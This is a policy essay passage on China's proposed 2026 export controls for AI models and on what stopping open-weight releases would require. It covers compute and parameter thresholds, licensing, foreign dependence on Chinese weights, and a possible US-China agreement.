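In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to seize the "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that in the same speech he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to stop companies from releasing these models publicly.

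On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The proposal covers models that people deploy overseas but, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), leaves out access through websites, apps and other online services. China used the same list in 2020 to gain a say in any sale of TikTok, by adding technology of the kind the app uses to recommend videos.

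The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". It would also restrict a large model if it meets any of these conditions, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations
- it has more than 2 trillion weights
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten

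Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, points out that K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the size limit. K3 is unlikely to have reached the limit on operations. Counting only the 104 billion weights it uses for each token, its training would have needed:

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is more than ten times what the K2 Team used for pre-training. GLM-5.3 is far below the size limit but much better at hacking than K3, so a rule based on size alone would miss it. To be covered, it would need to count as one of the world's ten most capable models, which could depend on which abilities officials chose to rank.

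Companies may still export restricted technology with a licence, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft also excludes technology already made public through open-source release, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), so it would not apply to K3's existing weights.

Companies had to start registering some overseas transfers on the day the ministries published the draft. A week later, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could publish models openly and license them abroad. 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, reported in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models. The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

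These approvals suggest that China isn't about to stop open releases, but they also show that its companies no longer decide alone whether to publish their models. A ministry that approves most models today could become stricter later without announcing a new policy.

The draft is almost the reverse of recent American practice. The US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5, a closed model on Anthropic's servers, but has left published weights largely alone. China would leave online access unrestricted and control the transfer of models themselves. This is closer to Hinton's argument, because nobody can take back a model once it has been transferred. It would also suit Chinese companies that want foreign customers to pay for a service instead of downloading a free model.

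### Countries that rely on Chinese weights

If China stopped open releases, foreign users would keep their old models but have to pay a Chinese company for access to newer ones, and that company or its government could cut them off. A British startup that chose open weights to avoid depending on Anthropic would then depend on Moonshot in the same way. Chatham House cites an estimate from the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

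European governments have a similar problem. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

National AI projects often begin with another developer's weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six built wholly or partly on models from Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. If Mistral and the Chinese developers all stopped publishing weights, these projects could keep fine-tuning old models or start again with a fully open one such as Olmo, but either choice would probably leave them well behind.

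China also has reasons to keep supplying weights. Free models win foreign users and support its claim to offer poorer countries an alternative to American companies. Xi has promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as an attempt to counterbalance American influence. A licensing system would let China reward friendly governments with weights it withheld from the public.

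### What an international agreement would need

Keeping weights closed, as Hinton prefers, would require at least the United States and China to stop their developers from publishing models above some level of ability. The two countries have agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons, and AsiaOne reports that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of this limits model releases, but officials could use the dialogue to compare tests and discuss which abilities worry both sides.

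An agreement on open releases would be easier to monitor than one on secret training. If Moonshot published a forbidden model, everyone would know within hours. But people would already have copied it by then, so the threat of punishment would have to deter the release. China would also need confidence that American companies weren't using the agreement to remove cheap competitors, and the United States would worry that Chinese developers were privately giving weights to the army.

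Other countries could still publish models that the United States and China had banned at home. France, for example, might let Mistral release one. The two governments could threaten to withhold chips from countries that didn't join the ban. That might work for several years, because training a leading model takes so many chips, but the two governments would then decide what the rest of the world could publish.

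### The power to stop releases

To stop releases reliably, a government would need to know who was training large models, inspect the results and punish anyone who published without permission. It would also need to make companies guard against theft and distillation. Officials could use the same powers to protect a favoured company or to deny a model to critics and foreign rivals. The Fable order showed how quickly the US government could cut off a closed model.

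Hinton could reply that governments already have comparable power over enriched uranium, and that most people accept it because the alternative is worse. Legislators could also limit the new power by restricting it to weights that fail a published test, requiring officials to give reasons, and letting developers appeal to a court. Research papers, training code and weaker models would stay unrestricted. These limits would not satisfy Konwinski, because he objects to who makes such decisions, but they would be much less dangerous than letting a minister ban any model by letter.

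The amount of power needed also depends on how long the government wants to keep a given ability out of public hands. To delay releases by a few months, it has to control only the few developers close to the frontier. To prevent them permanently, it has to control more organisations each year as training becomes cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by two thirds every year. After five years it would be:

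$100 million / 3⁵ ≈ $410,000

Thousands of companies and many criminal groups could afford that. A government that still wanted to keep such models out of circulation would have to monitor ordinary data centres and small businesses, and persuade other governments to do the same.
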